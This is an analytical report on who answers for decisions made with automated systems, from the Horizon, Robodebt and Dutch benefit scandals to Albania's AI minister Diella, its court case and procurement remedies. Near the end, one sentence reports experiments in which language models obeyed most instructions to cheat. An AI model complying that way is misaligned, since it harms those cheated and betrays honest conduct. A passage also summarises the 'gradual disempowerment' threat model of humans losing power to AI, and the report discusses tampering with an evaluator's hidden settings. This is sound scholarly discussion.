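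The police have moved slowly too. Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* reported that at the end of November the police were focusing on 15 suspects and had interviewed 12 of them under caution, but were still preparing the files prosecutors need before deciding on charges. The commander in charge had said he would need 210 investigators to finish those files by late 2027 or early 2028, but he had 135. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* compared an earlier government grant of £2.8 million for this work with the £86 million the Post Office had paid to a single law firm.

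Paula Vennells, the Post Office's chief executive from 2012 to 2019, told the inquiry that she had been too trusting of colleagues. She received a national honour in 2019 and lost it in 2024. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* (2026) reported that a disciplinary case against the company's former general counsel moved forward in June 2026. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reported that the redress schemes had paid £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants by 30 September 2026. Taxpayers funded those payments. Fujitsu has accepted a moral obligation to contribute, but The Justice Gap reported that it had paid nothing so far.

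The Ministry of Justice opened a review of the presumption in January 2025, but the presumption was still in force on 10 March 2026, when the House of Lords debated an amendment to the UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill*. An earlier version of the amendment would have brought back section 69 and required prosecutors to offer "a reasonable demonstration" that their hardware and software were reliable. Lord Keen, for the Conservatives, said the need to remove the presumption was "now clear", and Lord Beamish called it an "absurdity", according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Peers also discussed changing court procedure rules, which would keep the presumption but might make it easier to challenge.

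Removing the "computer is right" rule would have given the subpostmasters only limited help. *Government considers ending 'computer is right' rule following Horizon scandal* (Legal Cheek, 2025) reports that the ministry pointed out that a new rule of evidence would not deal with deliberate failures to disclose. The Post Office could also have found a witness to say that Horizon worked if it had needed one, and a Fujitsu engineer did testify in Horizon's defence at Misra's trial.

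### Delays and penalties compared

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clear warning | Government lawyers, 2014 | A parents' lawyer, 2014 | Subpostmasters, 2000 |
| Official admission | 2019 | 2019 | 2019 |
| Delay | 5 years | 5 years | 19 years |
| Who took the blame first | Benefit recipients | Parents | Subpostmasters |
| Main consequences for those in charge | Findings of misconduct against 12 officials | Resignation of the cabinet | Loss of an honour; police still investigating |

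The length of the delays depends on what counts as a warning. The British delay would be 23 years if counted from the errors of 1996, and the Dutch delay would be two years if counted from the ombudsman's report. However the delays are counted, the people with the least power took the blame first.

In all three countries, the authorities treated the system's output as true until the accused person disproved it, but the evidence was in the authorities' hands or had been thrown away long before. Victims also had trouble finding out about one another. A British subpostmaster who believed that hers was the only branch with a problem had reason to doubt herself, but she would have suspected the software if she had compared notes with a hundred others. Unpublished rulings in Australia and blacked-out files in the Netherlands also kept victims from learning about similar cases.

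Courts, journalists and members of parliament forced all three organizations to admit fault, which none had done after checking its own system. This fits Bovens's view that accountability needs a forum with the power to demand answers.

### Did the machines protect anyone?

It can reasonably be argued that the automated systems did not shield people from blame. Once the facts were out, no inquiry blamed the software alone. The Australian commissioner named a former prime minister, a Dutch cabinet fell, and British detectives are investigating people, some of whom may go to prison. This is consistent with the American experiment in which participants blamed the algorithm but did not blame the judge any less.

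The people in charge mostly did not blame the automated systems. Morrison pointed to his department's advice and Vennells to colleagues she had trusted, which are excuses heard in any large organization. Britain's infected blood scandal, in which the health service gave patients contaminated blood products in the 1970s and 1980s, involved no computer, yet an official finding of a cover-up came only in 2024. A long delay is therefore poor evidence that automation caused it, and nobody has compared these three cases with a fair sample of scandals over decisions made on paper.

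But the systems helped officials most before anyone needed a scapegoat, by making false accusations look like routine results. Nobody at the Post Office had to call Misra a thief on their own authority, because the accounts showed money missing. A manager who relied on Horizon could tell himself that he was reading a figure off a screen, whereas an auditor who invented a £24,000 shortfall would have been lying. Many managers probably did rely on it in good faith for the first few years.

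The delay also greatly benefited the people at the top. Morrison became prime minister in 2018 while Robodebt was still running. Campbell became head of the department of foreign affairs in 2021, before anyone had publicly questioned her about the cabinet proposal. By the time an inquiry could hold these people to account, some had left the jobs in which they might have had something to lose.

An official offered a bribe weighs it against pF, the chance of punishment times the size of the penalty. If he discounts the future by 10 percent a year, a penalty that would cost him €1 million today counts as about €620,000 if it arrives after five years, and about €164,000 after nineteen. An arrangement that postpones blame can therefore weaken deterrence nearly as much as one that prevents it, even if every guilty person is eventually named.

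The uneven blame is harder to explain away than the delay. The courts sent 236 people to prison on evidence from Horizon, and seven years after the High Court's judgment nobody had been charged over the prosecutions. In Australia, serving officials risked demotion, while retired ones risked only written criticism. If this pattern holds, officials have good reason to expect blame to come late and be mild.

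### What would carry over to an AI minister

A firm that loses a tender is much better placed than a parent with a €10,000 debt. It has lawyers and usually a short, fixed period in which to complain, and a mistaken score doesn't send anyone to prison. Stored evaluations might reveal faults sooner than Horizon's records did, if losing firms can obtain them. None of the three systems had a title or a face, so these cases cannot show what difference those would make.

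The burden-of-proof problem does carry over, and it gets worse with a language model. *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence*, a response by academics to the British review, calls both section 69 and the presumption that replaced it outdated for systems that work with probabilities. An expert could find and demonstrate the bugs in Horizon, but a model that gives a hospital design 70 points for quality when 80 would have been fairer may have no bug. It is then working as its developers intended, so the losing firm cannot rebut a presumption that it works properly.

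The losing firm may not know that it has grounds for complaint. The woman with the false Robodebt notice knew what she had earned, and Misra knew that she had not stolen the money. Their certainty kept the campaigns going for so long. A builder whose design gets 70 points cannot tell from the score alone that it was wrong, and the taxpayers who pay for the worse building will never be notified. With an AI evaluator, the years before the first warning could be the longest part of the delay.

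## Who answers in law for what an AI official does

A firm that suspects its score was wrong needs somebody to complain about. A court can order a ministry to repeat a tender or pay damages, but it cannot order Diella to do anything, because software has no legal existence apart from the people and bodies that own and use it. Albania's Constitutional Court confirmed this in autumn 2026, in a case about whether the president could lawfully add a "virtual minister" to the government by decree. The judges dismissed the case without answering that question.

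### Two sentences in two decrees

President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama prime minister by decree no. 331 of 12 September 2025. The decree's second article made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, the virtual minister for AI. Decree no. 333 of 15 September appointed the rest of the cabinet and included the same provision. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister* described the result as a virtual ministry led by an AI "minister".

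Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party challenged this in the Constitutional Court. According to Radio Nacional's *Sot mblidhet Gjykata Kushtetuese për Diellën*, they asked the judges to repeal only article 2 of the first decree and one sentence of the second, so winning would have left Rama and his human ministers in office.

Gazment Bardhi and the lawyer Marash Logu represented the group. According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), they argued that the president had upset the separation of powers by creating a new ministerial structure and giving the prime minister duties that neither the Constitution nor any statute provides for. They also argued that the decrees broke the rules for appointing ministers. That point is hard to dispute if Diella is a minister, because the Constitution requires ministers to be eligible for parliament,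 and only adult citizens are.

The judges examined the case on 26 May 2026 from documents alone, according to Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026). They announced the dismissal on 8 October and published their reasons on 9 November.

### Why the court dismissed the case

The Constitution lists the kinds of case the court can hear, and ATV, a Bosnian broadcaster, reported that the judges considered three of them. One is the review of normative acts, which are general rules such as a regulation on tenders. Members of parliament can ask the court to test such a rule before it has harmed anyone. The judges found that the challenged provisions applied only to the newly appointed prime minister and laid down no general rule, so the court could not review them as normative acts.

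The court also settles disputes in which one state body accuses another of taking its powers. Radio Nacional (2026) reported that the opposition group lacked standing to bring one, because it had not identified a power that the decrees infringed and that belonged directly to one-fifth of the members of parliament. Rama could presumably have brought such a dispute, but he was very unlikely to do so over his own minister.

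The court can also check whether someone qualifies for a constitutional office. But in a passage quoted in Klan Kosova's *Kushtetuesja nuk e njeh ministren “Diella”, por rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së*, the judges found that there was no "specific constitutional official" to check, regardless of the decrees' wording.

Under this part of the reasoning, if Begaj had appointed a foreigner as minister, the court could have examined whether she qualified. Oddly, because he gave the title to something that could not hold it, there was no appointment to examine. The majority could fairly reply that a court limited to certain kinds of case cannot add another just because the facts are strange.

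The same opposition has got past this stage in another case. On 16 September 2025, the day after the second decree, parliament changed its rules to create more committees. The Constitutional Court of Albania's *Decision no. 18* (2026) lists Bardhi and Logu as the representatives in the challenge to that change too. They won, and Alfa Press' *The Constitutional Court annuls the Assembly's decision* (2026) reported that the judges objected to the rushed procedure, which had affected the members' own freedom of expression. The applicants in that case could point to a more direct injury to themselves than any the Diella decrees had caused them.

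### The ruling and the remarks around it

The court decided only that the request failed, which left the decrees in force, as Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reported. It did not rule that they were constitutional. Some coverage blurred this. TV Klan's *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale “Diella* (2026) reported that Diella's appointment remained in force, although the judges had found no appointment to the cabinet. A 24 Ore headline said the court had found that the prime minister had the power to create the platform, but the reasons 24 Ore quoted contain no such finding. One of them weighs against it, since the judges wrote that the provision was not in itself a sufficient legal basis for new powers, duties or structures.

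The finding on Diella's status is clearer. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) carries passages quoted by the Albanian news agency ATSH, in which the judges describe a computer program that does not represent a real person, cannot act independently and has no rights of its own. The rules on who may hold office therefore do not apply to it. It isn't a ministry either, because it has no organizational structure, no property and no legal responsibility for its acts. The judges called it an instrument for processing procurement data faster, which describes its purpose rather than anything it is known to have done.

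The dismissal depends partly on that finding. It does not depend on the court's general remarks about AI in government, which lawyers would call *obiter dicta*, things said in passing that may influence later judges but did not decide the case. The judges had never dealt with AI before, and they used the occasion to set out several conditions, which Radio Nacional reported:

- AI cannot change who holds a public power. In the judges' words, a technological tool "cannot create, expand, transfer or replace" it.
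- Its use in exercising public power needs a clear and foreseeable legal framework, especially where the results may affect people's rights, duties or legal interests.
- People and institutions must supervise the system, keep it secure, protect personal data, and prevent discrimination and algorithmic bias.
- It must be possible to suspend the system if someone may have manipulated or compromised its data.
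- Responsibility always stays with the body or official to whom the law gave the power, and technology is no excuse for avoiding it.

In its last condition, the court very plainly rejects the accountability shield. Somebody needs the authority to act on the condition on suspension, and AKSHI would have been a poor choice for that role under the two leaders whom prosecutors have charged.

The condition on legal frameworks may cause the government the most trouble. If AI that affects people's legal interests needs a clear legal basis, and the decrees are not a sufficient basis for new powers, the government will have to find another before Diella scores real bids. Otherwise, a losing firm could reasonably ask which law allowed the scoring.

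One judge agreed with the dismissal but thought the reasoning went too far. He thought it was enough to find that the provisions were not general rules. The opposition had not brought a dispute over powers or a challenge to anyone's eligibility, he wrote, and a court may choose which law applies to a request but may not change the request. He also worried that a later applicant with a better claim on either ground might be barred by *res judicata*, the principle that stops a court from hearing a settled matter again.

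### The two dissents

Judges Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi would have examined the substance and repealed the provisions as incompatible with the Constitution. In their view, a minister must be a natural person, because the office carries political and legal responsibility for decisions. They did not accept that calling Diella a minister was only a political choice or a matter of image, because the title conflicted with the laws on how the cabinet and the state administration work.

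The majority and the dissenters agreed that a program cannot be a minister. The majority concluded that there was no minister and so nothing to review, while the dissenters concluded that the president should not have decreed one. The majority's position is simpler on jurisdiction, but it leaves the government free to keep using the title. According to Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*, the cabinet's website described Diella as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence and credited it with documents bearing "its digital seal".

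Under EU law, only a legal person, such as a company or public body, can create an electronic seal, so that seal cannot be Diella's own if Diella has no legal personality. Anyone with a faulty certificate would need to know which public body's seal it carried, and the website's description makes that harder to tell.

### A named prime minister and nobody responsible

The decrees make Rama responsible for Diella, yet EFE found that the government had never named anyone legally responsible for Diella's decisions. Both can be true because the decrees cover setting up and running the system, and running an evaluator is different from awarding a contract. If a ministry's tender goes wrong, the procurement law indicates that the ministry is responsible. The decrees do not give Rama the power to sign the ministry's contracts.

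Strictly speaking, Diella also makes no decisions in law, because the Constitutional Court's reasoning implies that every decision made with it belongs to a human official or public body. The government's failure to name a person responsible for Diella's decisions is therefore a smaller legal gap than it sounds. It is still a practical problem, because several people could have caused a bad contract award, and they answer for different things in different forums.

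| What went wrong | Who should answer | Where |
|---|---|---|
| An unlawful award | The contracting authority | Review body, then the courts |
| The choice to introduce and keep the system | The prime minister | Parliament |
| A bribe to change a setting | Whoever took it and whoever paid | Criminal courts |
| A defect in bought software | The supplier, under its contract | A claim by the state |
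| A careless but honest setting | Unclear | Perhaps an internal inquiry |

A named person would help most in the bottom row. A road engineer signs her drawings, so if the bridge fails, everyone knows whose calculation was wrong. The government could also require a signature from whoever approves an evaluator's instructions and weights. This would be an inexpensive first step toward what Rama himself called for at the UN.

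### Firm A looks for somebody to sue

Suppose the health ministry had used Diella to score the bids for its hospital wing, with 60 percent of the weight on price and the rest on quality. Firm A lost to firm B by 88 points to 90 because the system gave A's design 70 points for quality and B's design 90. A would have won with a quality score above 75.

A cannot sue Diella, and would fail if it sued Rama, who did not award the contract, or OpenAI, which made A no promise about tenders. AKSHI may have configured the system badly, but the ministry ran the tender and chose to rely on the score, so A's complaint is against the ministry. The ministry can then take the matter up with AKSHI.

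Under Albania's procurement law, A can complain to the ministry and to the Public Procurement Commission, the review body, and then go to the administrative courts. The deadlines are measured in days. Speed matters because once B has signed the contract and poured the foundations, a court is more likely to award A money than the job.

Some objections have to come even earlier. The rule that bidders must have built three hospital buildings in five years appears in the tender documents, so a firm should normally contest it before bids are due. A could not have contested secret instructions to an evaluator by then, because it could not have known about them. In *eVigilo* (2015), a Lithuanian case, the EU Court of Justice held that a bidder could still challenge the award criteria after the authority explained its evaluation, if the bidder could not have understood them before. The same reasoning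 seems to cover a hidden prompt.

Such judgments don't bind Albania, but they indicate what A might demand, because Albania's 2020 procurement law closely follows the EU directives. The EU's 2014 procurement directive gives an authority 15 days from a losing bidder's request to tell it the winning bid's characteristics and relative advantages. Telling A only that B scored 90 wouldn't meet that requirement. The ministry would have to explain what was better about B's operating theatres, and someone there would need to understand the score well enough to defend it.

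The model's own written explanation would not be enough. To test the score itself, A or an independent expert would need:

1. The criteria, weights and full instructions as they stood at the deadline, which would show whether anyone changed them after seeing the bids.
2. The text that the system extracted from A's bid, in case it missed a drawing or half an appendix.
3. The model version, its settings and the result of every run.
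4. The names of the people who could change any of these, with a log of what they did.

With the third item, an expert could repeat the evaluation. If A's design scored above 75 in 40 out of 100 runs while B's stayed at 90, the ministry would have trouble arguing that B's bid was better rather than luckier. But repeating the evaluation requires someone to keep a working copy of the model. The EU directive requires authorities to keep their documentation for at least three years after an award, but the lawmakers who wrote it in 2014 probably did not have language models in mind. If the supplier withdraws the model after 18 months, the ministry may be unable to rerun the score even if its paper file is complete.

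The fourth item matters because of the rules on conflicts of interest. The directive covers staff who take part in a tender and also those who "may influence the outcome". A technician whose brother works for B would be covered if she could edit the evaluator's instructions, even if she never opened a bid. In *eVigilo*, the Court of Justice held that a losing bidder does not have to prove that an expert was actually biased. Once the bidder produces objective evidence of a conflict, the authority must investigate. Few firms will find that evidence unless they can learn who had access.

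B will object that its design contains trade secrets. In *Varec* (2008), a dispute over track links for Belgian tanks, the Court of Justice held that the body hearing a complaint must be able to see everything and then decide how much to pass on to the other side. An AI evaluation could work the same way, provided the review body has someone who can rerun a model.

A is in a much better position than the subpostmasters in the Horizon cases, who had to show that the computer was wrong, because a contracting authority has to give reasons for its choice. EU courts have annulled awards by EU institutions because the reasons were inadequate, without finding that the wrong bidder had won. If Albanian courts took the same approach, a ministry that could not explain its evaluator's scores could lose the case even if the scores were right.

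If the hospital is already half built, A can ask for damages. The Court of Justice held in *Ingsteel* (2024) that national law cannot rule out compensation for the lost chance of winning a contract. If the contract would have earned A €500,000 in profit and A should have had a 40 percent chance of winning it, its claim would be worth about €200,000. The health ministry would pay that from public money, and whoever set the weights would lose nothing unless the ministry or a prosecutor took action against them.

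### EU rules on automated decisions

Albania became a candidate for EU membership in 2014 and had opened every group of chapters in its accession talks by November 2025. It has agreed to bring its laws into line with the EU's, and in December 2024 it adopted a data protection law modelled on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Until Albania joins, its courts cannot refer questions to the Court of Justice, and bidders there cannot rely on an EU regulation as they could in a member state.

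Article 22 of the GDPR seems to offer what a losing bidder needs. It gives people a right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A state can make exceptions by passing a law with suitable safeguards, and the right also has exceptions for consent and for decisions necessary to a contract.

In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the article by having a person sign whatever the machine proposes. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a score that predicted whether she would repay. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Under SCHUFA's argument, neither company would have had to explain the result, because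 the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA had not refused the loan.

A tender system that only "recommends" could fall under the same reasoning if officials nearly always follow its recommendations. The test concerns what happens in practice, as does the question of what an official does when she disagrees with the output.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the customer could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. If the credit company claimed a trade secret, it had to show the information to a court or data protection authority,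 which would weigh the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

Firm A cannot use Article 22 to contest the score for its bid, because the GDPR protects natural persons and A is a construction company. A self-employed architect bidding to design a small clinic probably could, if the other conditions were met. Engineers whose CVs form part of A's bid also have rights over their personal data, but the decision that hurt them was formally about A.

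The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not fill the gap. It puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, and its list of high-risk uses includes tools for hiring, welfare benefits, individual credit scoring, policing, border control and the courts. Evaluating public tenders is not on the list, so software that chose the firm to build a hospital would not count as high-risk. Tenders were presumably left out because the list concentrates on harm to individuals' safety and fundamental rights, and a lost tender looks like a commercial matter.

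An evaluator could still count as high-risk because of something else it does, such as rating the creditworthiness of a sole trader. The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but only those that relied on a listed high-risk system. Without new legislation, the European Commission can add uses to the list only within the areas already on it, and procurement would be hard to fit into any of them.

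The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Albania aims to bring AI into procurement in autumn 2027. Even if tender evaluation were a listed use and Albania were an EU member, the software could arrive before the duties applied.

The older procurement rules would therefore help a losing company far more than either of the laws written to address automated decisions. They require the authority to justify its choice whether a person or a machine compared the bids, and they protect companies as well as people.

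### What a name is worth

Rama answers to parliament for setting up and running Diella. Members can question him and, in principle, remove him. But a majority of them voted for his government, so most of those who can punish him belong to his own party. The Constitutional Court's dismissal of the case leaves the question of Diella's title largely to them.

Ordinary ministers face the same problem. For example, prosecutors accused Belinda Balluku, Rama's deputy prime minister, of interfering in tenders for large road projects. She told parliament in November 2025 that she had done nothing wrong. The special court for corruption and organized crime suspended her from office, and Rama asked the Constitutional Court of Albania to lift the suspension, in the case published as *Decision no. 8* (2026). Alfa Press' *Who are the judges who voted against Rama and Balluk* (2026) reported that the judges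 split 4–4 on 6 February 2026, which left the suspension in place.

Prosecutors can investigate a member of parliament without parliament's permission, but they need it to make an arrest. After the Constitutional Court's vote, Tirana Times reported that attention had returned to parliament, where the ruling majority could lift Balluku's immunity or keep delaying. Everyone knew which minister the accusations concerned, but the case still depended on a vote by her political allies. It also shows that Albania's prosecutors and judges are willing to act against very senior people, so parliament may be the weaker part of the system.

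A rough calculation shows how much clear responsibility can add to the deterrent against bribery. Suppose an official's help is worth €400,000 to firm B, and the official would lose €1 million if punished. Suppose also that investigators have a one-half chance of tracing a favour to a particular person when the settings have no named author, but would be certain to trace it if every setting were signed. If the authorities punish only 2 percent of the favours they can trace, signatures raise the official's expected penalty from €10,000 to €20,000, and the deal still pays well. If they punish half, signatures raise it from €250,000 to €500,000, and the official would do better to refuse.

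A country with weak investigators would therefore gain little at first from naming a person for every setting. It would still be worth doing, because recording the names takes almost no effort and a better prosecutor could use them years later, if the time limit for bringing charges had not run out.

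## Whether AI titles accustom people to rule by machines

The Constitutional Court found that Diella is not a minister, but the government can go on calling it one. Some critics think the title matters even without legal force, because the public will get used to machines in office and object less when one receives real authority. Others regard such titles as publicity that people will soon forget. Defenders reply that an AI minister does some good by starting an argument about AI in government and putting pressure on officials to reform.

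### How a title could lead to real power

According to the argument about normalization, a government first gives a program a title but no power, so few people see a reason to resist. It then adds a name, a face and a voice, which make the program easier to imagine in a human job. Other governments do something similar, and the idea stops sounding strange. Officials then give the program real work, such as ranking bids. Nobody decides afresh whether it should do this work, because a minister for procurement could be expected to deal with procurement.

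Some well-known psychology experiments fit the early steps. In *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), Freedman and Fraser asked Californian homeowners to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving on their front lawns. Of those they asked outright, 17 percent agreed, compared with 76 percent of those they had earlier asked to display a tiny sign about safe driving. As for the face, Waytz, Heafner and Epley reported in *The Mind in the Machine* (2014) that people in a driving simulator trusted a self-driving car more if it had a name, a gender and a voice.

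In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how repetition can make a danger seem ordinary. Engineers found damage to the seals of the space shuttle's booster rockets after several flights. With each safe return, the damage looked more acceptable, until a seal failed in 1986 and seven people died. Unlike the shuttle, Diella has no record of success to reassure anyone, because it is not known to have evaluated a tender. But a minister that does nothing also avoids scandalous mistakes, and several quiet years might reassure people almost as well.

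The Albanian case doesn't follow the sequence very closely. Rama began with the biggest claim, that Diella would award every public tender, and later described an assistant that prepares documents and analyses risks. Retreating from the bigger claim could still make people more accepting. In an experiment that Robert Cialdini and colleagues published in 1975, students were first asked to work with young offenders every week for two years. After refusing, half agreed to take a group of them to the zoo. Of the students who heard only the smaller request, 17 percent agreed. An AI that analyses risks may likewise seem modest to people who remember the claim that it would award every tender.

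However, people could refuse the favours requested in these experiments, whereas nobody asked Albanians to consent to Diella. The experiments show that an earlier request can change what a person agrees to a few minutes or weeks later, but they do not show that a title changes what a country will accept.

The last step is the most important, and it can happen without any announcement. Suppose officials overrule an AI evaluator in 20 of its first 100 tenders, in 10 of the next 100 and in 2 of the 100 after that. The system would then be the decision-maker in practice, though nobody gave it that power on any particular date. The Constitutional Court has remarked that such uses need a clear legal framework. Creating one would require a public decision at the start, but not another when officials stopped disagreeing with the system.

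The same thing can happen with software that has no title. The Dutch tax authority's risk model and Australia's Robodebt scheme gained great power over people's lives with no official title or persona, and most citizens had never heard of them. Critics would therefore have to show that a title makes the process faster or easier.

### Losing control without any AI ministers

John Danaher, the philosopher who described the retribution gap, gave a more general warning in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He uses "algocracy" to mean government in which algorithms collect and organize the information behind decisions and shape how people can respond to it. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them to some degree. Many algorithms work in ways that few people can follow. As officials rely on them more, the public is less able to understand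 decisions or take part in them, so the decisions lose legitimacy even when their results are good.

Someone who thinks good results are enough to justify a procedure will reject the first part of this argument. Danaher also doubted that either resisting such systems or finding ways to live with them would fully work. Resistance means giving up real benefits, and a human reviewer adds little if she can't follow the system she is reviewing.

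A program's title makes no difference to Danaher's argument. A human minister who signs whatever an opaque program recommends would be part of an algocracy, but a chatbot that directs people to the right form hardly would be, even with a seat in the cabinet. By his standard, a language model that gives a hospital design 70 points for quality is more worrying than a program that adds up scores using published weights.

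*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments, economies and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. A state needs workers who pay taxes, soldiers who will fight and clerks who will carry out its orders. If AI does most of this work, the state has less reason to listen to its citizens, who might keep their votes but lose much of their bargaining power. This could happen without any AI system seizing power. Firms and governments that use more AI may outcompete those that use less, which makes the process hard for any one of them to stop.

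Experiments by Köbis and colleagues give some support to the claim about clerks: people refused most instructions to cheat outright, while language models obeyed most of them. But the larger argument assumes that citizens' economic usefulness is a main source of their power. Courts, constitutions and elections may protect citizens for longer than Kulveit and colleagues expect.

Kulveit and colleagues do not claim that ceremonial appointments cause this loss of power. If they are right, replacing 5,000 tax clerks with AI would matter much more than appointing one AI minister. Their account of culture leaves some room for the argument about titles, since people who come to see AI as a proper source of authority might resist less. Danaher explains why such acceptance would be bad, and Kulveit and colleagues explain why it might be hard to reverse, but whether a title produces it remains an open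 question.

### A costume, a pregnancy and a borrowed face

The government has made Diella seem about as human as it could, with an avatar in the traditional dress of Zadrima, a region in northern Albania. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the government wanted to combine heritage with digital ambition for audiences at home and in the large Albanian diaspora. It reports that Diella made many Albanians abroad proud of Albania as a modern country, while people in rural areas with poor internet felt the experiment had little to do with their lives.

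In October 2025 Rama announced at a conference in Berlin that Diella was pregnant with 83 children. He meant 83 AI assistants, one for each member of parliament from his Socialist Party, and he expected them to be ready by the end of 2026. The assistants would follow the debates, tell members what they had missed while out for coffee, and suggest whom to attack in reply. Ta Nea reports that he also spoke there of giving every ministry trained AI teams to find inefficiencies and automate repetitive tasks.

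Apart from the pregnancy metaphor, the announcement describes note-taking software for one party's politicians. It also presented party workers as the system's family, although Rama had praised the system for having no cousins.

The virtual minister's face belongs to Anila Bisha, an actor with a career of almost 40 years. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that Bisha was at home with her family, watching Rama present his cabinet, when she saw him appoint a minister with her face. She laughed at first, but later worried about what her double would say, particularly in parliament.

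Her lawsuit names the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, the private company that helped make the avatar, and Rama himself. She wants €1 million for non-financial harm. Her contract for the e-Albania chatbot lasted only one year, so even if a court decides that it also covered a minister, the government would need some other permission to have used her face after it ended. Elton Peppo, a law lecturer at the University of Tirana, told Shehu that the case is mainly about personal data, which under Albanian law includes a person's image and voice. The government says the claim has no basis.

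In early 2026 the administrative court in Tirana refused to suspend the avatar immediately but allowed the main case to go ahead, as Ta Nea reported in March.

Bisha says people address her in public as "Minister Diella". She told Reuters that some think she is a member of the government, and that she has suffered online harassment and unwanted attention in the street. Her account is the most direct evidence that the persona has affected how Albanians think, but she is one person and is seeking damages, and some of the people who call her this may be joking. It also doesn't quite support the argument about normalization, because someone who takes Bisha for a minister has accepted a human minister and may not have understood that Diella is a program.

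The confusion would matter for accountability, though, because a person who believes that a human runs the ministry has no reason to ask who writes the AI's instructions.

### The Emirati cabinet adviser

If Diella made such appointments seem ordinary, other governments would likely copy it. The United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan gave AI systems seats on official bodies around the same time.

On 20 June 2025, almost three months before Diella joined Albania's cabinet, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the UAE's prime minister, wrote that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the UAE cabinet in January 2026. It would also advise the boards of all federal bodies and government companies, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025). Given the dates, Albania can't have inspired the plan. The plan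 could have influenced Albania, but nobody has produced evidence that it did.

The plan seems to have gone ahead in some form. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* describes the system in the present tense as an advisory member of these boards, but does not say what it has done there. Later, on 2 September 2026, the cabinet approved a Cabinet AI Advisor, made up of 32 specialized advisers that assess policies and laws and recommend what to do. The official account, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, mentions no vote for the system but says its recommendations draw on an approved set of sources. Whoever approves those sources therefore has some influence over the advice.

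Middle East AI News' *UAE Cabinet adopts AI Advisor System* connects the new adviser with the system announced in 2025, but it is unclear from the official account whether they are the same.

At the same meeting the cabinet approved another system, supported by AI, for issuing its decisions quickly and without interruption. The official account says that the system will work within a "governed framework" but does not say how much ministers will still decide for themselves. Of these cases, this one comes closest to the predicted sequence, because in less than fifteen months AI went from holding an advisory title to helping issue decisions.

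But the cabinet made an explicit decision each time. It also approved a list of federal services to move to agentic AI, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. Abu Dhabi had already announced in January 2025 that it wanted a government run fully on AI by 2027. A government with that ambition would probably have added these functions without first giving a program a title, and the title may be a result of the ambition rather than a cause of what followed.

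### The AI director in Kazakhstan

On 26 September 2025, 15 days after Rama presented Diella, an AI system called SKAI joined the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the fund that owns Kazakhstan's main state companies. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) introduced SKAI as a voting "digital independent member" that would analyse regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. SKAI took part in its first meeting on 17 October, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025).

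Later documents make the appointment sound less significant. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, from its sustainability report for 2025, lists SKAI as one of eight members but not as one of the four independent directors. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, a draft share-listing document for the national railway company, calls SKAI an additional member "on a pilot basis" and describes the appointment without mentioning a vote.

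SKAI would have trouble passing an ordinary test of independence, because it runs on a supercomputer that belongs to Kazakhtelecom, one of the companies in the fund's portfolio. A human director who relied on one of those companies to stay alive would have an obvious conflict of interest.

SKAI's vote probably matters little. If all eight members vote, it can determine whether there is a simple majority only when the seven people split four to three, which is presumably rare on a board chaired by the prime minister. There is no known public record of how SKAI has voted. Vyacheslav Polovinko, a media analyst, pointed out to Fergana News that people would write SKAI's prompts and that the public would never see those prompts.

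Polovinko also said the appointment was "perhaps" a nod to the Albanian minister. The dates make this possible, but there are other explanations. At the start of September, before Diella's appointment, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev had announced a three-year drive to make Kazakhstan a digital country. Another member also left the board the day before SKAI joined. Fifteen days is a short time to prepare such a system, so Albania may have influenced the decision to give SKAI a title more than the decision to build it.

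Praise from abroad can also make an idea look respectable. In February 2026, two months after the arrests at AKSHI, Diella received an award for government innovation at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. According to Shehu, the organizers chose it from more than 1,500 entries.

### The case that it is only publicity

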